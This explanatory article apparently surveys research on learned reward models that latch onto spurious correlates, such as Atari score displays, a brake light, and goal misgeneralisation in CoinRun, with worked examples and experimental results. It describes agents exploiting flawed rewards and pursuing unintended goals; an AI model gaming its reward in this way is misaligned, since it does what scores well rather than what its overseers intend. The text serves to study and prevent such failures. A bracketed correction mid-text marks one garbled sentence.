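# Learned reward models that rely on score displays and other spurious correlates

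## How a reward model is trained and why it can settle on the wrong feature

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions based on observations is its policy. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward the agent collects over an episode.

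For an arcade game, the designer can define the reward as the points scored. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the designer wanted. The common solution is to train a second neural network, the reward model, on evidence about which behaviour is good. The agent then trains on that network's output instead of a hand-written reward.

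The training data always show good behaviour together with whatever accompanies it. A network can fit these data by relying on an accompanying feature, called a spurious correlate, and ignoring what matters. For example, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a reward model for the Atari game Seaquest that depended mainly on the score display. Most experiments on this problem date from 2017 to 2023, and nearly all use tasks with a known reward. The researchers hide this true reward from the agent, train the agent on the learned reward, and then use the true one to measure how well it did.

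### Two test beds

The first test bed is a set of Atari 2600 games. Researchers convert each frame to an 84×84 greyscale picture and stack the latest four, so that the input also shows motion, such as where a ball is heading. The input has 28,224 pixel values, and none is marked as more important than the others. Christiano and colleagues passed the stacked frames through four convolutional layers (layers that scan a picture for local patterns) and a layer of 64 units to produce one number, the predicted reward.

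The second test bed is simulated robots, where the input is a short list of numbers. Take Reacher, a flat arm with two joints whose fingertip should touch a target. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, give the reward model thirteen numbers: the cosines and sines of the two joint angles (four), the coordinates of the target (two), the angular velocities of the joints (two), the offset from fingertip to target (three) and the torques at the joints (two). The true reward is

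$$r = -\lVert p_{\text{fingertip}} - p_{\text{target}} \rVert_2 - \lVert a \rVert_2^2$$

where $a$ is the pair of torques. So only the last five numbers matter, and the other eight are distractor features: inputs that play no part in the true reward. This is the attraction of robots for the purpose. One can say in advance exactly which inputs a good reward model should ignore, which is much harder to do for 28,224 pixels.

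### Three ways to fit a reward

The simplest method is regression. The researcher already has the true reward for each transition (a step from one state to the next) and trains the network to reproduce it, usually by minimising the squared error. Someone who has the true reward doesn't need a model of it, so this method is useful as a test rather than in practice. Michaud and colleagues trained their reward models this way, on the play of an expert agent, because it should give a more faithful reward than learning from noisy human judgements. If a model trained this way still learns the wrong feature, errors in the labels can't be the cause.

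The second method uses preferences. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked in which clip better things happened. People could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of work, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and it is not obvious how to write a reward for that behaviour. In other runs, they replaced the person with a program that always picks the clip with more true reward. These labels are synthetic preferences, and most of the later experiments rely on them.

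Turning comparisons into a reward takes a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $\hat r$ for the predicted reward at one step and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for its sum over a clip $\sigma$. The model assumes that a person picks clip 1 over clip 2 with probability

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}$$

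Only the difference between the two sums counts. Equal sums give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. (Elo ratings in chess rest on the same idea.) Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum_i \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \right]$$

where the sum runs over all the labelled pairs, $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 of pair $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the person chose clip 1, 0 if they chose clip 2 and $\tfrac12$ for a tie. If the network gave 95% to the clip that the person did choose, the pair adds 0.05 to the loss; if it gave that clip 5%, the pair adds 3.0.

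This loss does not determine the reward's average level, but that ambiguity is harmless. Adding 10 to the reward at every step raises the totals of two equal-length clips by the same amount, so no prediction changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the output to a fixed mean and spread before the agent trains on it. The loss also leaves a second, less harmless ambiguity, discussed below.

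The third method starts from ranked demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced it as T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation. In outline:

1. Collect a few demonstrations, which can all be poor, and rank them from worst to best. For most of the Atari games the set was twelve full episodes, which the authors took from an agent at successive stages of its training.
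2. Pick two demonstrations at random, cut a snippet of equal length from each, and label the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one. In Atari the better run's snippet must start no earlier in its episode than the other one does in its own, which avoids matching the end of a bad run against the start of a good one.
3. Sum the predicted rewards over each snippet and apply the Bradley-Terry loss. Repeat for thousands of snippets.
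4. Train a policy on the finished reward model by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no further labels.

Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues drew 6,000 pairs of snippets to get more training data. Some of these labels must be wrong, because a good episode has dull stretches and a bad one has lucky moments, and the method relies on the errors averaging out. The final policy beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. Brown and colleagues say one advantage of ranking is that it helps to identify features "correlated with rankings". The loss rewards the model for using any such feature, which is why the model can settle on the wrong one.

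### Why the loss cannot tell a cause from its correlate

In all three methods, the loss depends only on the reward model's predictions on the training data, so two models that make the same predictions there get the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add that a comparison carries at most one bit of information. If every pair in the data sets a large red box against a small blue one, and the person always picks the large red one, no number of comparisons will show whether they chose it for its size or its colour.

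A case with two inputs shows what training does in this position. Let the reward model compute

$$\hat r = w_1 x + w_2 z$$

and let the true reward be $x$ itself, so that $z$ is a pure distractor. One could think of $x$ as a robot's progress towards a target and of $z$ as some other reading that climbs alongside it. In every state of the training data, $z = 3x$. Substituting gives

$$\hat r = (w_1 + 3 w_2)\, x$$

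The loss now depends on the weights only through $s = w_1 + 3w_2$. This holds for both squared error and the Bradley-Terry loss, because a clip's total is $s$ times the sum of $x$ over the clip. The correct weights $(1, 0)$ give $s = 1$, but so do $(0, \tfrac13)$, which ignore $x$, and $(-2, 1)$, which penalise it. All three pairs fit the training data perfectly, along with any held-out data in which $z = 3x$, so they all pass the usual check for overfitting. Collecting more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

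Which of these does training actually produce? Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = L'(s), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = 3 L'(s)$$

Every step therefore moves $w_2$ three times as far as $w_1$. If both start at zero they stay in the ratio 1:3 for the whole of training. With squared error the process comes to rest at $s = 1$, which means $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$. On the training data the first term then contributes $0.1x$ and the second $0.3 \times 3x = 0.9x$, so $z$ supplies 90% of the predicted reward. (With the Bradley-Terry loss and error-free labels $s$ never comes to rest, since larger rewards keep pushing the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The ratio stays 1:3 all the same, and so does the 90%.)

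None of this is visible until something breaks the link between $x$ and $z$, which a policy in training is likely to do.

| State | $x$ | $z$ | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training state | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Better training state | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Policy raises $z$, $x$ stays put | 1 | 10 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Policy raises $z$, gives up on $x$ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
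| Policy raises $x$, $z$ stays put | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.1 |

The agent receives a reward of 0.3 for each unit of $z$ and 0.1 for each unit of $x$, so it gains more by increasing $z$ unless $z is hard to move. As the last row shows, an agent that doubles the true reward without changing $z$ receives only 10% more reward from the model. Given the third and last states as a pair of one-step clips, the model would assign an 88% probability to the wrong one being preferred.

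The figure of 90% depends on the set-up. If $z = kx$, the share that $z$ supplies is $k^2/(1+k^2)$: half at $k=1$ and 99% at $k=10$. The units of measurement alone can therefore determine how far the model relies on the distractor. Rescaling all inputs to the same spread, a common precaution, brings the share down to one half, which is still a bad reward. Adam, the variant of gradient descent that Tien and colleagues and Brown and colleagues used, divides each weight's slope by that slope's recent size, so the two weights move in step and $z$ supplies 75% at $k=3$. Regularisation doesn't help either. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, and of all the pairs with $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$, the pair with the smallest such sum is again $(0.1, 0.3)$. A penalty on absolute values, which people use to drive needless weights to zero, would remove the weight on $x$.

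Real correlates are rarely exact, so suppose instead that $z$ is $3x$ plus noise, where $x$ has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The loss now has a single lowest point, at the correct weights, and gradient descent on squared error will reach it if it runs long enough. But at $(0.1, 0.3)$ the mean squared error is already down to 0.0009, against a variance of 1 in the reward itself. To reach the correct weights from there, training has to move in a direction in which the loss is about ten thousand times flatter than in the direction it has just descended. A common rule, which Tien and colleagues also used, is to stop training once the loss on held-out data no longer falls, and that rule would quite likely stop it at $(0.1, 0.3)$.

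### Which feature wins in a real network

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a general version of this arithmetic for linear networks, which have layers but no nonlinear units. They split a network's output into components that training fits at different speeds. Each component's speed depends on its eigenvalue, a number computed from the data. When most examples share an incidental attribute, the components that track it have larger eigenvalues. The network learns these components first, and they still influence the output more after training ends.

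The best evidence for nonlinear networks comes from controlled experiments. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial data with a "core" feature that gave the right class 90% of the time and a "shortcut" that was no more reliable but easier to extract, for example because its signal was many times larger. Then they measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than an ideal classifier would. Linear models showed almost no bias. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create one, and adding depth increased it. When the shortcut's signal was large enough compared with the core feature's, networks relied more on the shortcut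 even when it was the less reliable of the two. Area had the same effect in pictures, where a standard image network relied more on the object that covered more pixels.

The two papers don't quite agree about linear networks. Hermann and colleagues prove that the bias is absent there, but their proof assumes that the data within each class vary little, and they vary the strength of a feature's signal. Lim and colleagues instead vary how many examples carry the attribute, keep the spread within each class, and find that this spread causes the lasting imbalance. The two-input example is therefore a fair picture of a linear model when the correlation is perfect or nearly so, but it overstates reliance on the distractor when the correlation is loose. It probably understates that reliance for deep networks, which can use a distractor even when the data contain enough evidence against it. Both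 papers study classifiers rather than reward models, but the Bradley-Terry loss is a classifier's loss (which of these two clips is better?), so the results should mostly carry over.

Hwang and colleagues tested this directly in reward models, using a simulated robot arm and two cubes of different sizes. The correct behaviour was to handle the larger cube, which always had the same colour in the training comparisons for each task. With camera images as input, a plain Bradley-Terry model for the picking task put 83.3% of held-out pairs in the right order. When the researchers swapped the colours, the figure fell to 16.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The two figures add up to 100%, as one would expect from a model that goes by colour alone. A perfect correlate in the training data doesn't guarantee this error, however. When the model got a list of numbers instead of images, accuracy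 fell from 98% to 54% on the picking task but only from 100% to 98.7% on a pushing task.

### Causal confusion and the brake light

This error is called causal confusion, a name that comes from work on imitation. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings, without any reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two imagined networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A sees the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a small light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both networks match the recordings well, but only B drives properly on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, but in the recordings it predicts braking very well and is a far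 simpler cue than a pedestrian in the road.

Causal confusion is a model's reliance on a correlate in place of the cause. Its characteristic sign is that giving the model more information makes it perform worse. de Haan and colleagues reproduced this in several control tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In the Atari game Pong, they printed that action on the screen as a small number. The network given this number had a lower error on held-out recordings but scored worse when it played. They also cite other researchers' earlier driving experiments in the video game GTA V, in which a network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that did not. However, it covered only 145 units of distance on average, compared with 269 for the other network, and had about twice as many collisions.

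Held-out data can't expose the problem, because the light and the braking go together in those recordings too. Exposing it takes an intervention, which the recordings don't contain. If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver wouldn't brake, which would show that the light is not a reason for braking.

Michaud and colleagues applied the example to rewards. A reward model that learns from the same driver might reward braking while the light is on. This confusion seems to do more harm in a reward model than in cloning.

 

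[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The confusion costs more here than it does in cloning."]

In cloning, the mistake only makes the car fail to brake, but in reward learning it is part of the reward that the agent maximises. The agent therefore has an incentive to keep the light on in any way it can find.

### The causal graph and reward misidentification

Tien and colleagues draw the situation as a graph with four kinds of variable besides the reward and the label:

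- Causal features $x$ determine the true reward. In Reacher these are the offset to the target and the torques.
- Nuisance features $z$ have no effect on the true reward, but they can correlate with $x$, either because the two share a cause or because of the way someone collected the data.
- Hidden features $u$ affect the true reward and are missing from the model's input. A person may judge a feeding robot by whether food falls off the spoon, while the model receives only the position of the spoon.
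- Labelling noise $\eta$ covers people's errors and biases. It acts on the preference label and leaves the true reward alone.

The arrows run from $x$ (and $u$, if present) to the true reward, and from the true reward and $\eta$ to the label. The learner gets $x$, $z$ and the labels, and fits a function $\hat r(x, z)$. Nothing in the fitting forces the weight on $z$ to zero. A hidden feature makes the problem worse, because a nuisance feature that correlates with $u$ carries information that $x$ lacks, so using it lowers the loss. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes much the same structure for the reward models that train chatbots, with response length as a typical nuisance feature.

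Tien and colleagues use "reward misidentification" for cases where the learned reward has a low error on held-out preferences, but a policy that optimises it does poorly by the true reward. The low error rules out a model that had too little data or capacity. To rule out a failure of reinforcement learning, they also check that the learned reward scores the bad policy above a policy trained on the true reward. Their experiments with simulated robots met all of these conditions.

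In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study the same gap mathematically and attribute it mainly to distribution shift, where the optimised policy visits states unlike those in the training data. They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees a good policy even in the worst case. However, an error that is low by ordinary standards may not be low enough, and the model can still lead to a bad policy.

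Causal confusion and reward misidentification often occur together, but either can occur alone. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model for a small grid world in which the agent must reach a goal block. The agent covers the block when it arrives, and the model learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. Policies trained on this wrong rule still did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. A model can also misidentify the reward while using only causal features, if it combines them wrongly. For instance, it might reward a signed distance when the true reward depends on the absolute value.

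### How goal misgeneralisation differs

A similar failure can happen even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general pattern, in which a system learns to pursue an unintended goal even though all the feedback it received was correct.

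Goal misgeneralisation and reward misidentification have the same statistical cause. "Reach the coin" and "run right" earn identical rewards in training, just as $(1, 0)$ and $(0.1, 0.3)$ have identical losses. In goal misgeneralisation, the policy learns to follow a correlate even though the reward is right, whereas in reward misidentification the reward model itself relies on a correlate, and the policy may be correctly optimising the reward it is given.

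One can often tell misgeneralisation from a misidentified reward by scoring the bad behaviour with the agent's training reward. The CoinRun agent scores badly when it misses the coin, whereas an agent trained on a misidentified reward scores very well. Both faults can also occur together, since a policy can misgeneralise from a learned reward as easily as from a hand-written one.

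## Score displays in Atari reward models

Atari games show the score on the screen, and in most of these experiments the score is also the true reward. A reward model that receives the whole screen therefore has the true reward in its input. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced the score area with a black background in all seven of their games because a network could use it to "trivially infer the reward", but they didn't test whether a network would. In 2020, Michaud and colleagues left the score on the screen and examined what their reward models relied on.

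People usually judge a reward model by training a policy on it and watching the policy play. If the policy plays badly, the reward model may be wrong, or reinforcement learning may have failed to find a good policy for a good reward. Comparing the model with the true reward would distinguish these cases, but real applications have no true reward available. Michaud and colleagues wanted a way to check the network itself before training any policy on it. They also expected reward models to be easier to understand than policies, just as a passenger can know that a driver is going to the airport without being able to predict each turn.

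### Three ways to inspect a reward model

Gradient saliency measures how much the predicted reward changes when one input changes very slightly. For a transition from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, one computes

$$\frac{\partial \hat R}{\partial (s, a, s')}$$

which gives one number per input. Plotting the sizes of these numbers as a picture gives a saliency map, a picture of how strongly each part of the input affects the output. For the two-input model $\hat r = 0.1x + 0.3z$ from the previous section, the gradient is 0.1 for $x$ and 0.3 for $z$ in every state, so the method would expose the distractor at once. A deep network has a different gradient in every state, and one has to look at many maps. The gradient also covers only tiny changes. When a score goes from 3 to 4, whole pixels switch between black and white, and the gradient at the 3 needn't predict what the network does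 with the 4.

Occlusion maps test larger regions of a picture. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed the version that Michaud and colleagues used, though they applied it to policies. With a reward model in place of the policy, it works like this:

1. Make a blurred copy $A$ of the frame $I$ with a Gaussian blur of width 3, which turns each pixel into a weighted average of its neighbours.
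2. Choose a spot on the screen and build a mask $M$ that is close to 1 at that spot and fades to 0 within about fifteen pixels.
3. Mix the two pictures, pixel by pixel, so that only the area around the spot is blurred: $I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$.
4. Run the network on both pictures and record $\tfrac12 \big(\hat R(I) - \hat R(I')\big)^2$.
5. Move the spot and repeat until the spots cover the frame, then colour each one by its result.

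Greydanus and colleagues moved the blurred spot five pixels at a time. On their 80×80 frames, that takes 256 runs of the network instead of 6,400, and they found the maps just as usable. They blurred the region instead of covering it with a grey square because a square adds edges and a colour that the network may react to. A blur mostly removes information, such as the exact position of a ball. If the input is a stack of frames, the blur also hides how the region changed from one frame to the next.

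They checked the method on agents with a known fault. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame to encode the move an expert would make, and trained one set of agents to copy the expert from these frames. A control set got random hints. All the agents matched or beat human baselines, and the researchers couldn't tell the two sets apart by their play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the two sets in all three games tested. When 31 students watched videos of an agent of each kind playing Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as more robust. With saliency maps added to the videos, 58.1% did.

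The remaining tool is the counterfactual input. A researcher builds an input by hand, often one that the environment would never produce, and compares the model's output with what a correct rule would give. This takes more work than a saliency map, because each input has to separate two particular hypotheses. Michaud and colleagues therefore used saliency maps to come up with hypotheses and counterfactual inputs to test them. (They also tried integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and Shapley values, which are other ways of assigning an output to its inputs, and found that these performed poorly.)

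Many researchers use saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour without testing the explanation experimentally. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment.

### A reward for the missing goal

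Michaud and colleagues began with CoinFlipGoal, a grid world that the previous section mentioned as a case of causal confusion without bad behaviour. The agent moves around an 11×11 greyscale image. At the start of each episode, a coin flip puts a goal block in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it covers the goal and 0 otherwise.

The reward model receives two images, the state before the move ($s$) and the state after it ($s'$). The correct rule is to find the goal in $s$ and check whether the agent is standing on that spot in $s'$. The rule needs $s$ because an agent standing on the goal hides the goal block in $s'$. The gradient maps were bright in $s'$ and faint in $s$, so the network couldn't be following this rule. The researchers guessed that it had instead learned to detect a missing goal block, which needs only $s'$.

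Three hand-made transitions tested this guess:

| Hand-made transition | Correct reward | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | about 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | about 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | a large negative number |

The results confirm that the model responds to visible goal blocks. In the last row, each extra block also seems to lower the output further, which the saliency map couldn't show. This would mean the network learned a penalty for each visible goal rather than a yes-or-no rule. On CoinFlipGoal itself, the penalty and the true reward give nearly the same numbers.

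The researchers then built a second environment, TwoGoals, with a block in each corner. The reward model was badly wrong there, giving about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative values the rest of the time. But a policy trained on these values earned almost the same true reward as one trained on the correct reward. Reinforcement learning depends on which states get more reward than others, and the model still gave the most to goal states, likely because the agent still hides one block when it stands on a goal.

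Michaud and colleagues describe a grid world where an object deletes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. The learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, and the true return would be zero. Nobody could have predicted from the saliency map alone that the learned reward would be harmless in TwoGoals but disastrous in this environment.

### Seaquest and Breakout

The Atari reward models were convolutional networks that took only $s'$, the stack of the four latest frames, as input. The training target was 1 at steps where the player scored and 0 at all other steps. The researchers used occlusion maps for these models because the objects in these games cover blocks of neighbouring pixels.

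In Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, the ball was the region that most often affected the reward model's output. This is a sensible feature to use because the ball's position and direction indicate whether the player is about to score. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies, the score display was the region that most consistently affected the output.

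Both games show a score, so it isn't obvious why only one of the models used it. The explanation that Michaud and colleagues give is a difference in timing. Seaquest updates the display in the same step as it gives the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later. Suppose the player scores a single point at step $t$ with 40 points already on the display:

| Step | True reward | Seaquest display | Breakout display |
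|---|---|---|---|
| $t-1$ | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| $t$ | 1 | 41 | 40 |
| $t+1$ | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| $t+2$ | 0 | 41 | 41 |

In Seaquest, a network whose input is a stack of four frames can get every row right by checking whether the score digits changed between the last two frames. It doesn't need to know what the digits mean. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, and this delay determined which feature the model learned. The same check gives 0 at the step that should be 1, and 1 at the next step, which should be 0. The four frames that end at step $t$ all show 40, so the display doesn't yet include the point just scored, and the network has to find the reward in the game itself.

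To test the dependence, the researchers ran the finished reward models on screens without the score. The Breakout model still gave 0 and 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest model's output became much noisier. This is good evidence that the Seaquest model depends on the display, but it doesn't establish how the model uses it. The paper doesn't include a more direct test, such as pasting a changed digit into a frame where nothing had happened and checking whether the output jumps to 1. The idea that the network responds to a change in the pixels is therefore a plausible inference.

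An Atari agent can change the score display only by scoring. As long as the display stays on the screen, a reward model that detects changes in it will give close to the correct reward, even to a policy that plays nothing like the expert. In this respect the score is a safer correlate than the brake light, which a driver might be able to switch on without braking for anything. Leaving the score visible mainly harms the experiment, because a researcher may conclude that a method can learn what counts as good play from pixels when the network has only learned to detect changing digits. A robot cleaning a table has no score display. Michaud and colleagues therefore recommend removing the score whenever Atari games are used to test reward learning.

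### Returns with and without the score

The researchers also trained policies on these rewards for 10 million steps each, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used the same reward models throughout, all trained on screens that showed the score. The returns below are in true reward, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Game and screen | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
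|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

In Seaquest, the return on the learned reward fell by 24%, from 712 to 540, when the score disappeared. The reward model's loss of its main feature may not explain this drop, because the return of policies trained on the true reward fell by 47%, from 1,746 to 934. The true reward doesn't depend on the display. In Breakout, the reward model gave the same output without the score, yet the return on the learned reward fell by 37%. If reliance on the score had caused these losses, the percentage drop should have been larger in Seaquest than in Breakout.

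These figures can't isolate the harm done by a score-reading reward model, because removing the score from the environment changes the policy's input as well as the reward model's. Separating the two effects would require hiding the score from the reward model but not from the policy. It would also help to test a reward model trained without the score from the start, which the study doesn't do. The paper gives a single number for each condition, without error bars, and PPO results can vary a lot between runs, so part of the pattern may be noise.

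The gap between the two middle columns is also hard to attribute to the score. With the display in place, the learned reward produced about 40% of the true-reward return in both games, although one model used the score and the other used the ball. The shortfall probably had the same cause in both games. It may be that the reward models had seen only an expert's play, while a policy at the start of training visits quite different screens.

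A policy with the correct reward may do worse without the score because the display tells it how far the game has progressed. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports an extreme case from Sonic the Hedgehog, where the reward is progress to the right. A policy that saw only the scoreboard and its timer still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. The levels play out the same way each time, so the timer is enough to decide when to jump. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on 11 levels outside the training set from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The display can therefore help a policy on the game it trained on, which is what the Seaquest and Breakout returns measure, but hurt it in new settings.

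Atrey and colleagues tested a policy's dependence on the score more directly in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Their saliency maps often highlighted the score as strongly as the player's own figure. Using a version of the game with an editable internal state, they changed only the displayed number. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at the same intervals, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four interventions changed the agent's total reward over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 samples, typically because the agent died early. The resets and random numbers did the most damage. The displayed number has no effect on Amidar's enemies or passages, so the agent must have been using it to choose its moves, possibly as an index into a memorised route. The saliency maps barely changed, even where the play got much worse. This fault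 differs from the one in Seaquest because the Amidar agent had trained on the true reward, and nothing rewarded it for what the display showed. The fault is confined to that one policy, whereas a reward model that relies on the score determines what every later policy trains towards, including a policy that can't see the score.

### Reading a change and reading a level

Michaud and colleagues trained their models by regression on the reward of each step, not on preferences. With preferences, a reward model can exploit the score in another way. Write $D_t$ for the number on the display at step $t$. The true reward at that step is the change in the display, $D_t - D_{t-1}$, and over a clip that runs from step $a+1$ to step $b$ the rewards add up to

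$$\sum_{t=a+1}^{b} r_t = D_b - D_a$$

A model can reproduce this sum if it detects changes in $D_t$. If it responds to the size of $D_t$ instead, its output is high on every frame late in a good game, including frames in which nothing happens.

Regression on single steps penalises a model for reading the level of the score, because most frames that display a high score carry a reward of 0. Synthetic preferences between short clips also penalise this, though less strictly, since the label depends on how much each clip added to the score. With ranked demonstrations, the label depends on which whole run ended higher, and every snippet from the better run inherits it. Suppose run A collects 400 points over 1,000 steps and run B collects 100. A 50-step snippet from step 600 of run A will display roughly 240 points, and one from step 500 of run B roughly 50. The snippet from A should gain about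 20 points and the snippet from B about 5, but points come in bursts, so A might easily gain nothing in its 50 steps while B gains 10. Comparing the changes in score would then favour the wrong run, even though comparing the levels would still favour the right one. Brown and colleagues' rule that the better run's snippet must start no earlier than the other run's snippet makes the level an even better predictor. If the display is visible, the Bradley-Terry loss on ranked demonstrations therefore favours the level over the change.

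The one-step delay in Breakout's score display would not stop a preference model from using changes in the display either. The delay made a change-detecting regression model fail because regression compares predictions with rewards at each step. A preference label covers a whole clip, and over 25 steps a delayed display changes as often as one without a delay, unless a point is scored right at the edge of the clip.

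Rewarding the displayed score gives the agent different incentives from rewarding changes in it. If the model outputs $cD_t$ at every step, each point adds to the reward at every step after the agent scores it. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a point scored at step 100 counts about 900 times, and a point scored at step 900 counts about 100 times. The agent still benefits from scoring, so the policy may look fine. But once the display shows a few hundred points, the agent gets more reward from staying alive than from taking a risk for the next point. Another problem is that a method such as T-REX is supposed to produce policies that beat the best demonstration, and such a policy will reach scores that were not in the reward model's training data.

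A reward model can read a level even without a printed score. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) trained small decision trees as reward models on the T-REX demonstrations, with the score hidden. For each branching point, they examined the game states that the tree was most and least likely to send left. In Breakout, the tree sorted states by how many bricks were missing and gave more reward when more were gone. They found no sign that it recognised the ball hitting a brick, which earns the points. The number of missing bricks is a level, much like the score. The regression model that Michaud and colleagues trained on the same game attended to the ball, which is what a model needs to predict a change. This contrast is what one would expect from the difference in labels, though the two studies differ in too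 many ways to be a controlled comparison.

No one seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to train the same Atari preference model twice, with the score visible and with it hidden, and then train policies on both. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players build empires over many turns. They fine-tuned a language model to compare two positions and pick the one that would lead to the higher final score. The positions were text descriptions that included each player's current score, gold, technologies, cities and units. Some labels were the average final score over eight replays of a saved position, and others were the final score of a single game that an agent had played. No person judged the positions, so these labels are closer to synthetic preferences than to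 human ones.

A "scoreboard trap" is a pair in which the position with the higher current score has the worse outcome. Under the game's default rules, 26% of the pairs with a clear outcome were traps. A model that relies only on the current score gets every trap wrong, so traps are a clean test for that reliance. The fine-tuned model got 77.8% of the traps right with the full description and 68.7% with every score number masked. With only the score numbers left, it got 11.3% of the traps right but 84.2% of the other pairs. These last two figures add up to nearly 100%, a pattern Hwang and colleagues also found when they swapped the colours of their cubes.

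More surprisingly, hiding the score made the model worse on the pairs where the score misleads. This is probably because about a quarter of the clear pairs contradict the score, so the model could learn during training when to discount it. Synthetic preferences in Atari can't teach this to a model that tracks changes in the score, because the labels are computed from the score and never disagree with it. Liu and colleagues don't state whether they retrained the model for each kind of input. If they only masked the text at test time, a model trained without the scores might do better than 68.7%.

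They also varied the source of the labels, which matters for any reward model that learns from someone's judgement. Two copies of the model trained on the same 3,592 pairs, one with replay outcomes as labels and the other with the preferences of GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger language model that saw the same descriptions, including the scores. The copy trained on replay outcomes got 61.0% of the traps right, while the copy trained on preferences got 39.1%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-5.6-sol got 33.0% right, and a warning in the prompt that visible scores can mislead raised this to 37.8%. Its reliance on the score had passed through the labels into the model trained on them. Masking the score in the reward model's input would not remove its influence on the labels.

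## Masking the screen and what still gets through

The obvious way to stop a reward model from using the score is to mask it by overwriting a fixed part of every frame with a single colour. Those pixels are then the same in good play and bad, so the network can't learn anything from them. Researchers have masked Atari screens since 2017, but they haven't all covered the same things, and a reward model can often get much of the hidden information from the rest of the screen.

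### How a mask works

Write $I$ for the frame, $c$ for the fill colour and $M$ for a grid of the same size as the frame, with 0 inside the hidden rectangles and 1 everywhere else. The masked frame is

$$I' = I \odot M + c\,(1 - M)$$

This resembles the formula for occlusion maps, with a flat colour in place of the blurred copy. A flat colour hides more, because a blurred four-digit score is still wider than a blurred two-digit one. The edges of the rectangle do no harm, since the same rectangle appears in every frame from the start of the network's training.

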